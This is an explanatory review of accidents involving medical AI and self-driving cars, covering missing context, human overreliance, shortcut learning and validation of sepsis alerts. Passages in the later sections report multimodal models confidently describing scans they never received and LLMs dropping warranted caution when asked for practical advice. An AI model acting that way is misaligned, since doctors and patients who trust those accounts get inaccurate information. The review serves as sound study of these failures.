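# Accidents with medical AI and self-driving cars: missing context in the machine and overreliance by people

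## The two parts of the accident: what the system misses and what the person fails to catch

Hospitals and carmakers use AI systems that do part of a skilled person's work, and a person is usually still responsible for catching the systems' mistakes. In some accidents, the system lacks or misreads information about the situation, and the person doesn't catch the error.

On the night of February 24, 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford that was controlling its own steering and speed hit a Honda stopped in a highway lane at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the Ford had not braked and that its driver had been looking mostly at the navigation screen (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). Similarly, a radiologist may give a mammogram the wrong rating because software suggested it,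 as many did in an experiment that Sánchez reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

Such an accident combines a context gap in the AI system with overreliance by the person. A context gap is a fact about the situation that matters for safety but that the system misread, never received, or was not designed to act on. The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or using it in situations outside its design.

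### The systems and the people who check them

The systems in question differ a good deal in what information they get and in how much checking a person can do.

| System | What it gets | What it puts out | Whose job it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader | A scan, an X-ray or a live camera picture | A mark on a suspicious spot, a rating or an alert | The radiologist or other doctor; for some eye screening, nobody |
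| Risk alert | Entries in the patient's electronic record | A score, with a warning when the score is high | The doctor or nurse |
| Surgical navigation | Scans of the patient and the position of the instruments | A display of where the instrument is in the body | The surgeon |
| LLM adviser | Whatever the user types or pastes in | A diagnosis, plan or answer in ordinary language | The doctor who asked, or the patient |
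| Partial automation | Cameras, radar and maps | Steering, braking and acceleration | The driver, at every moment |
| Driverless car | Cameras, other sensors and maps | All of the driving | Nobody continuously; remote staff answer the car's requests |

An image reader is a program that has learned from many labelled pictures to find signs of disease. When it marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at that spot and judge it with little effort. If the software fails to mark a tumour, nothing draws the radiologist's eye to it. Some eye-screening software works without a specialist. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program looked for damage to the retina and met its regulatory targets, with no specialist rereading the pictures.

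Risk alerts are harder to check. The software combines many entries in the record, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into one score, so the doctor has no single spot to inspect. Doctors and nurses also see the alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot tell how often the software is wrong across a whole hospital. The Epic Sepsis Model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

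Surgical navigation works a little like satellite navigation in a car. The surgical team scans the patient, sensors track the instruments during the operation, and a screen shows where each instrument's tip is on the scan. Some products use AI to outline organs, nerves or blood vessels. But tissue can shift after the scan, so the surgeon has to keep comparing the screen with the patient's body.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from text to answer questions in ordinary language. When it gives medical advice, it relies on the user's description of the case, so its answer may not account for a symptom the user leaves out. A doctor can check the answer, but Sánchez suggests that checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, though no trial has tested this directly. A patient asking at home usually lacks the medical training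 to check the answer.

US regulation also relies on a human checker. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains which programs for health professionals the agency oversees as medical devices. To fall outside that oversight, a program must, among other conditions, let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them, according to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Software that advises patients generally does count as a device, according to a summary by the training provider CITI Program, which adds that the FDA warns of people over-relying on automated suggestions when time is short. The condition for professional software requires only that the review be possible, so a busy doctor may still not do it.

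### Level 2 and driverless operation

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, provides the standard terms for how a driver and a car divide the work. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Most of the accidents at issue involve either Level 2 or driverless operation.

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE Update, 2022) states that drivers "must constantly supervise these support features", even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. Drivers must do this because a Level 2 system cannot recognize or respond to some objects and events, and the standard leaves those to the driver. Context gaps are therefore part of the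 design, and the driver becomes what the NTSB calls an "automation monitor".

SAE International's levels of driving automation describe the roles that the design assigns to the person and the system, regardless of what the person is doing. According to SAE, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". A buyer or an investigator can therefore learn from the label "Level 2" what the driver should do, but not whether drivers do it.

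The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as the roads, speeds, weather and time of day. SAE International gives the example of a system for limited-access freeways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. The hands-free mode in the San Antonio Ford worked only on certain mapped highways and up to 80 mph. A driver monitoring system uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive and gives warnings if not. In that Ford, a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's gaze and head position, and the first warning came after five seconds of looking away from the road.

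In driverless operation, nobody on board is responsible for watching the road. The car may be empty, and anyone in it is only a passenger. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tells car buyers that at Level 2 "You Drive, You Monitor", while in a driverless car "System Drives, You Ride".

People still help driverless cars through remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere give a car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The worker supplies the context the car lacked, while the car still does the driving.

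Remote staff at the robotaxi company Waymo check its cars much less closely than a driver would. Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond to requests from the car, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for roughly every 43. If the software misreads a scene without registering any difficulty, it sends no request, and the staff have no occasion to help. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped Waymo car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

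Practice differs between companies. Tesla told US Senator Edward Markey that its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, which counts as remote driving rather than assistance under the SAE definitions. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* covers seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their cars need help. All seven claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, which makes the machine a check on the person. That check can also fail, as when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

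### Words for the human part

Writers on automation use several terms for the human failure and do not all define them the same way. The NTSB notes that overreliance is sometimes called automation misuse or automation bias. Keeping the terms separate is useful because an eye-tracking camera can catch a driver who has stopped looking, but it would not help with a radiologist who looks carefully and then defers to the software anyway.

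Overreliance is the broadest term. It covers both a driver who reads messages while the car steers and one who turns on a highway driving system on a city street.

Automation complacency means monitoring a system less because it usually works. For example, a driver whose car has kept its lane for a year might look up from the phone less and less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention. The review found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

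Automation bias means favouring a system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. For example, a radiologist might see nothing suspicious in a mammogram but change the rating because the software gave a worse one, even though nothing in the image justifies the change.

The resulting mistakes come in two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The patient-safety magazine PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* gives the example of an excessive dose that nobody reacts to because the software shows no warning. In an error of commission, a person does the wrong thing by following the system's guidance, like a surgeon who cuts where the navigation screen indicates even though the visible anatomy shows that it is the wrong place.

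Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system or the person using it catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly cleared. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the Epic Sepsis Model against 38,455 hospital stays, its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

The last figure is low despite a specificity of 83% because sepsis is rare. Together the three numbers imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model would catch 22 of those and miss 44. It would also raise false alerts in 17% of the other 934 stays, or about 159. Nurses would therefore see about 181 alerts, of which 22 would be real. Nurses who learn from this to dismiss alerts are not showing automation bias, though they may dismiss a real one.

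Designers can usually raise sensitivity by setting off the alarm on weaker evidence, but this also causes more false alarms. Carmakers face the same tradeoff. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the San Antonio Ford did not slow the car for stationary vehicles, even ones it had detected. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking without cause affects the surrounding traffic.

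### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study can establish how often these accidents happen and why. The simplest studies, which test the system alone, can measure its errors precisely but leave out the person, whose influence can be large in either direction. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The LLM GPT-4 scored 92% working alone, but doctors with access to it scored a median of 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it.

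Investigations can show both parts of one accident in great detail. In San Antonio, the recorded data gave the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second. But investigators study the trips that end in a crash, so they miss the many on which a driver looked up in time. Patient-safety reports and lawsuits have a similar weakness, because someone must first notice that software played a role and then report it.

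Experiments are better at isolating causes because researchers can give people correct advice on some cases and wrong advice on others, and compare the results. But the setting is artificial. In the mammography experiment, the suggestions came from a simulated AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answer. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it is not a reliable guide to how often this happens in a clinic.

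Trials and statistics from everyday use come closest to showing whether these systems increase or reduce harm, which is what most people care about. A large trial can show that doctors with AI find more cancers than doctors without it. But the total does not show whether a particular cancer was missed because of the software, the doctor, or both.

Crash totals also depend on how carmakers learn of crashes. US carmakers must report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. The NTSB found that Tesla reported 2,439 incidents from July 2021 through December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than 10 each. Tesla's systems may differ from others in how often they crash, but Tesla also learned of 83% of its incidents from data that its cars transmit. Ford's data programs were not set up to detect such crashes,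 and the company learned of the one in San Antonio two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum.

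## Theory: why systems miss context, why people stop checking, and how the errors combine

A context gap can arise in four ways. The information may never reach the system, or the system may misread it. The system may read the situation correctly but have no rule or training that covers it. Or the designers may have programmed the system to hold back its response to avoid false alarms. It helps to know which of these happened, because a better camera won't help a car whose software disregards what the camera already detects.

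### Four ways to miss context

Some information never reaches the system. An LLM cannot take account of a symptom that the user didn't type, and a surgical navigation screen shows organs where they were at the time of the scan. Driverless cars can also lose information that they normally get from outside. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center and has advised NHTSA on safety, describes how twenty Cruise robotaxis lost their connection to the remote-operations center and caused a huge traffic jam.

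A system can also misread facts it has. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had located the bus correctly. But according to Cruise, a faulty model used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the back of this one would be, and rejected the lidar data. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a test of five LLMs on a CT scan of the head. One labelled a stroke caused by a blocked artery as a bleed, and put it on the wrong side of the brain. The two conditions need different treatment, since drugs that dissolve a clot can make a bleed worse.

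The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what happens when the software has no rule for a situation. An Uber test car hit her as she crossed the road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the car's software predicted an object's path partly from a typical goal for that kind of object. It usually assigned vehicles in a traffic lane the goal of following the lane, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians far from a crosswalk. The software could still detect from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

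The car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*. The software labelled her a vehicle, then changed the label several times. Each change erased the record of where she had been, and the software treated any object labelled "other" as standing still. The lack of a rule for jaywalkers and the wrong labels therefore made each other worse.

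In medicine, the equivalent of a missing rule is a gap in the training data. Toma and Yusupov report that X-ray classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can fail completely on children's wrists, which have growth plates, bands of cartilage that adults lack. On these images the classifiers' specificity drops sharply, meaning they wrongly flag many more healthy wrists as abnormal.

Uber's software also suppressed the car's response. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very abrupt braking, the software treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed all braking for one second while it checked the hazard. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* explains that Uber's engineers had added this pause to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The car was travelling at 43 mph when it detected Herzberg, a speed at which it covered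 about 19 metres in a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's threshold for hard braking, it would have needed about 26 metres to stop, so the pause used up a large part of the distance available.

Uber said it had disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior" and relied on the operator to step in, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). The final report instead describes the one-second pause. On either account, the designers accepted a limitation in the system because they expected a human to compensate for it. Ford made a similar choice when it designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at high speeds.

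### Missing understanding or fixable faults

Researchers disagree about whether these failures have a common cause. Cummings thinks they do, and argued in 2023 that neither LLMs nor driving software can "understand" a situation, its context, or the unobserved factors a person would consider.

Cummings starts from the fact that driving software learns from labelled images and responds to a new scene according to its statistical resemblance to them. No set of images can include every situation, so the software will sometimes encounter an unfamiliar one, and nobody can predict what it will do then. People in an unfamiliar situation can recognise that they are unsure and act accordingly, but Cummings holds that the software cannot determine whether its own estimate is good enough to act on.

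She illustrates this with a Cruise robotaxi that turned left across traffic in June 2022. The car had chosen a feasible path, but halfway through the turn it braked hard and stopped in the intersection. Its software had predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, though the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Prius went straight and hit the robotaxi, injuring people in both cars. On the podcast The Deep View, Cummings went further, saying that companies are "never going to solve" cars' difficulty in representing the world correctly. However, she sees clear advantages in using AI in vehicles and does not want a ban.

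In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings added that neural networks are nondeterministic, so a person who asks an LLM the same question twice gets two different answers. This argument is weaker, at least for programs that read images. Toma and Yusupov point out that a classifier with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same input. If it mistakes a child's growth plate for a fracture, it will do so every time it sees that image. Her other point still holds, because even a perfectly repeatable program can respond to a new image in a way nobody foresaw.

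Toma and Yusupov apply the argument to medicine. They write that a model's output is a statistical expectation drawn from the patients in its training data, so it cannot provide the certainty that a decision about one patient often requires. They estimate that complete diagnostic coverage would take 50,000 to 150,000 separate classifiers, once developers allow for subtypes, severity, patient groups and equipment. They also estimate that the devices US regulators and others have cleared cover less than 1% of this.

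The estimate assumes that each combination needs its own program, which may not be true. The point about certainty also applies to doctors. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of US adults who receive outpatient care, or roughly 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year. Toma and Yusupov accept that a well-calibrated model can give a useful probability for an individual patient, and they suggest adding a second program to warn the doctor when a patient differs too much from the training data. This would reduce the danger, although the first program would still not understand the patient.

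The opposing view is that many failures are ordinary faults, sensor limits or deliberate trade-offs, which engineers can find and change. The companies explained their own crashes this way. Cruise blamed a faulty model for the bus crash. After Herzberg's death, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changed, and the company told Fortune (2019) that it had made critical improvements to its program. Discarding the history was a programming choice, which engineers could reverse without giving the car a deeper understanding of pedestrians. During the one-second pause, the software had already registered an emergency, but a rule written by engineers held back the brakes.

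Work on LLMs gives some support to this view. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four LLMs business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgement in 92% to 100% of trials. When it asked for practical advice about the same data, they did so in only 7% to 18%. A one-sentence request to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships restored this caution in 71% to 100% of cases.

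This counts against Cummings's claim that LLMs cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough. The models could recognise weak evidence, but mostly did not mention it when someone wanted a recommendation. But Okumura told the models in a follow-up sentence what kind of mistake to look for, and a doctor who already knew that would have little need for the advice. The scenarios were also about companies adopting AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about medicine and little evidence about driving.

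Cummings predicts that unfamiliar situations will keep exposing new faults in self-driving cars. Investigators usually find specific faults after a crash, and engineers then fix them, but these repairs do not refute her prediction. Researchers could test it by measuring how often the systems fail in situations that the engineers did not anticipate and the training data did not cover, and whether that rate falls as the systems improve. If it falls steadily, whether the software "understands" the road will matter much less for safety.

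### Why people stop checking

The classic account of the human side is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also check that the automatic system is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better.

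Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for rare faults, so an alarm has to do it. But then someone must notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not check an alarm effectively after it has worked for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

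The half-hour limit does not apply to every task. A road offers more to look at than a gauge, and a radiologist actively searches each image. But when Cummings's team measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator, it also dropped on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were driving the car themselves.

Taking over also requires skill and up-to-date knowledge, and automation erodes both. Manual skills fade without practice. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. A driver who looks up from a phone to find a stopped car ahead has only a few seconds. The takeover also often comes when something unusual is happening, which makes the task harder than normal.

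Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Level 2 driving systems go against this advice because they rely on the driver in such emergencies. Bainbridge also mentioned a proposal to have computers track operators' eye movements and check that they were scanning their instruments properly, an early version of today's driver monitoring systems.

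Doctors usually have more time, but they face a different difficulty. Bainbridge argued that if a company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a task, the human has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. She called this "an impossible task". A doctor who consults an LLM that outscores doctors on written cases is in much the same position.

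In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described four ways that people relate to automation. Use means choosing to turn the automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting a system that could help, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a job without considering how people will do the rest of it. Their account therefore puts part of the responsibility for overreliance on those who design the job. For example, Uber's procedures required its test operators to watch the road and keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but also to report unusual events on a tablet, which gave them a reason to look away from the road.

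Preventing misuse and preventing disuse call for opposite design choices. If a hazard is rare and the designer wants few misses, the system will raise many false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect automation, describes how people then learn to ignore the system. It cites earlier work showing that a person and an alarm together may outperform the person alone only when the false alarm rate is fairly low. Suppressing doubtful alarms, as Uber and Ford did, can therefore make people more willing to heed the remaining ones, but it also leaves more hazards for the person to catch without help.

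In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their limited attention. On this theory, people can become complacent without being lazy or ignorant, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts become complacent too. A radiologist with a long list of scans has good reason to spend less time on the ones the software has cleared, and will usually be right to do so.

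A radiologist can miss a cancer even when it is reasonable to trust the software. Suppose a radiologist looks at 1,000 faint spots, of which 100 are cancer, and consults software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The software leaves 10 of the cancers unmarked, along with 810 of the 900 harmless spots. Only 10 of the 820 unmarked spots, or about 1%, are cancer, so the radiologist is right to worry less about them. But if the software has 90% sensitivity overall but misses half of faint cancers, then 50 of the 860 unmarked spots are cancer, or almost 6%. A radiologist who knows only the overall sensitivity will worry too little about the unmarked spots.

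The word "overreliance" can therefore mislead. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues warn in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that it can hide several causes and lead to remedies that do not address all of them. Telling the radiologist in this example which cancers the software tends to miss would help more than telling them to concentrate harder.

### Why a better system can get worse checking

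Each check takes time and attention, and helps only if the system has made an error that the person can find. As errors become rarer, the same effort catches fewer of them. The person also gets less practice at recognising them and has fewer reminders that they occur. This is why, in Bainbridge's last irony, the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

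If people check a better system less carefully, a tenfold cut in errors can still leave more of them uncaught, but only if people were previously catching more than 90%. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a careful person catches 95, so five get through. A better system makes only 10 errors, but the person has grown complacent and catches four, so six get through. If the person had caught only 60 of the original 100 errors, 40 would have got through, and the better system would be safer even with no checking.

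The consequences of an error also depend on how much of the job the system does. According to a lecture hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, partly because people lose track of the situation. The lecture's proposed remedy is transparency, meaning that the system should help people keep track of what is happening. Bainbridge had similarly written that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She noted that automatic control can compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control.

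### When the AI helps overall

Judging whether an AI system does more good than harm requires looking at the person and the system together. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi studied readers who used a computer tool to find cancer on X-ray films. They treated the reader and the tool as one system and asked how much the two tended to fail on the same cases. If a reader misses 20% of cancers, a tool misses 10%, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 2%. If the tool misses only cancers that the reader would also miss, both will miss 10%, and the reader adds no protection against the tool's errors.

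That calculation assumes that the tool doesn't change how the reader works. In practice it can make the reader better on some cases and worse on others. Let *f* be the share of cancers that the AI misses. Let *G* be the gain on the cancers it catches, meaning how much larger a share of them readers find with the AI than without it. Let *L* be the loss on the cancers it misses, meaning how much smaller a share of those the readers find. The change in the share of all cancers found is then:

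(1 − *f*) × *G* − *f* × *L*

The AI helps overall only if (1 − *f*) × *G* is greater than *f* × *L*.

In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, readers' median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had its prompts. Suppose the AI misses 100 of 1,000 cancers. At those rates, readers would find 71 of the 100 alone but only 39 with the AI, so using it would cause 32 extra misses. To reduce misses overall, the AI must help readers find more than 32 additional cancers among the other 900, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points.

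The 10% is an assumption, and the required gain changes a good deal with it:

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Number missed by the AI, out of 1,000 | Extra misses by readers | Gain needed on the other cancers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3.2 | More than 0.3 |
| 5% | 50 | 16 | More than 1.7 |
| 10% | 100 | 32 | More than 3.6 |
| 20% | 200 | 64 | More than 8.0 |

These figures are illustrative. The experiment had only ten readers and 60 examinations, which the researchers chose to include many AI errors, so the loss in a clinic could be quite different. The table also uses a loss of 32 points throughout, although readers may check a more accurate AI less carefully. But even in the worst case, where readers with the AI find none of the cancers it misses, an AI that misses 1% would need a gain of only about 0.7 points on the rest, while one that misses 10% would need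 about 7.9 points.

The possible gain is also limited. If readers working alone already find 95% of the cancers that the AI catches, the AI can raise detection of those cancers by at most five points. If detection falls by 32 points for the cancers it misses, the AI could help overall only if it missed fewer than about 13.5% of cancers. An AI that mostly marks obvious tumours may do little good even if its sensitivity is high, because readers would have found those tumours anyway.

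The calculation counts only cancers found. False alarms lead to further tests for healthy women, so a full comparison would also need a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found. The same condition applies to driving, with crashes in place of missed cancers, but the quantities are harder to measure. Researchers can show a mammogram to readers with and without the AI, but they cannot replay a near miss on a highway to see what the driver would have done alone.

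## Tests of medical AI on its own: missing history, misleading data and unfamiliar hospitals

Developers usually set aside some of their patient records to test a medical model and train it on the rest. The model has never seen the test patients, so a high score shows that it hasn't just memorised the answers. But the test patients went to the same hospitals as the training patients, where doctors used the same scanners and treated people in the same way. If the model has learned a pattern that holds only under those conditions, the pattern will still raise its score.

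### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. One program, which produced rules that people could read, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

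In the data, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked very well. The program had to make its prediction before admission, so its input included the asthma but not the intensive care that followed. It therefore attributed the effect of the treatment to the asthma. The rule also held for the test patients, because the asthmatics among them had received the same care. It would have failed only once a hospital acted on it and sent asthmatics home without that care.

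The researchers noticed the rule before any hospital used it. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma rule too, and knew ways to correct it, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. With logistic regression, the researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

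Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on the project's data on 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma pattern again. It also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and two less readable methods, so the researchers could inspect it without losing accuracy.

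### Chest drains and hospital signatures

The asthma rule is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the problem. X-rays contain shortcuts too. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect several conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

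About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for those cases and 0.77 for the rest. The overall AUC of 0.87 closely matched the published result for this kind of network, but it mostly reflected performance on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on someone noticing the collapsed lung.

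A model can also do worse on the hardest cases without relying on a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, so its overall sensitivity overstates how well it finds the fractures doctors most need help with.

Another shortcut is the hospital where an X-ray was taken. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so predicting it from the X-ray's source alone would have achieved an AUC of 0.861. The networks could identify the hospital from the image with more than 99.9% accuracy.

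The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at the two hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference raised the network's AUC on patients from those two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the shortcut. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because the data from there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

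These networks date from the 2010s, but newer models that handle both images and text have a related problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, on average, when asked questions about images they hadn't been given. Medical tests were among the easiest to answer this way. The models also described the missing images and reasoned from those descriptions. Their accuracy was partly due to badly designed tests whose wording gives away the answer, and it doesn't show that the models ignore an image when they have one. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. If an X-ray fails to upload, the model may still give the doctor a confident description of it.

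### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals that adopt a model on the strength of its developer's figures can end up with one that performs poorly, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 adults who stayed at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They reported the results described earlier, a sensitivity of 33% with only 12% of alerts correct, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

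Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis whom the model did flag. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 (7%) were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients an alert could have helped most.

The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well because a doctor already suspected sepsis. As in the chest-drain problem, a sign of treatment can stand in for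 the disease. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests at other hospitals with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong also led a test of this version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), covering 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The researchers set the alarm threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

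| Health system | AUC | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version beat the old one at all four. It did best where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict. But nurses and doctors would still see many false alarms.

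The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. At Michigan, that was 30% of sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing anyone its scores, so it could not influence treatment. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. However, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. The model was much better at telling sick patients from people well enough to go home than at identifying sepsis among the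 sick. Under the definition used to train it, its AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

Neither study tested whether the new alerts save lives. Epic told Wong's team that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first.

### Harmful advice from LLMs

An LLM can recommend many actions at once, so researchers need more than a count of right and wrong diagnoses. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examines what harm could result if a doctor followed a model's advice exactly. The study first appeared in December 2025 and now includes models from 2026.

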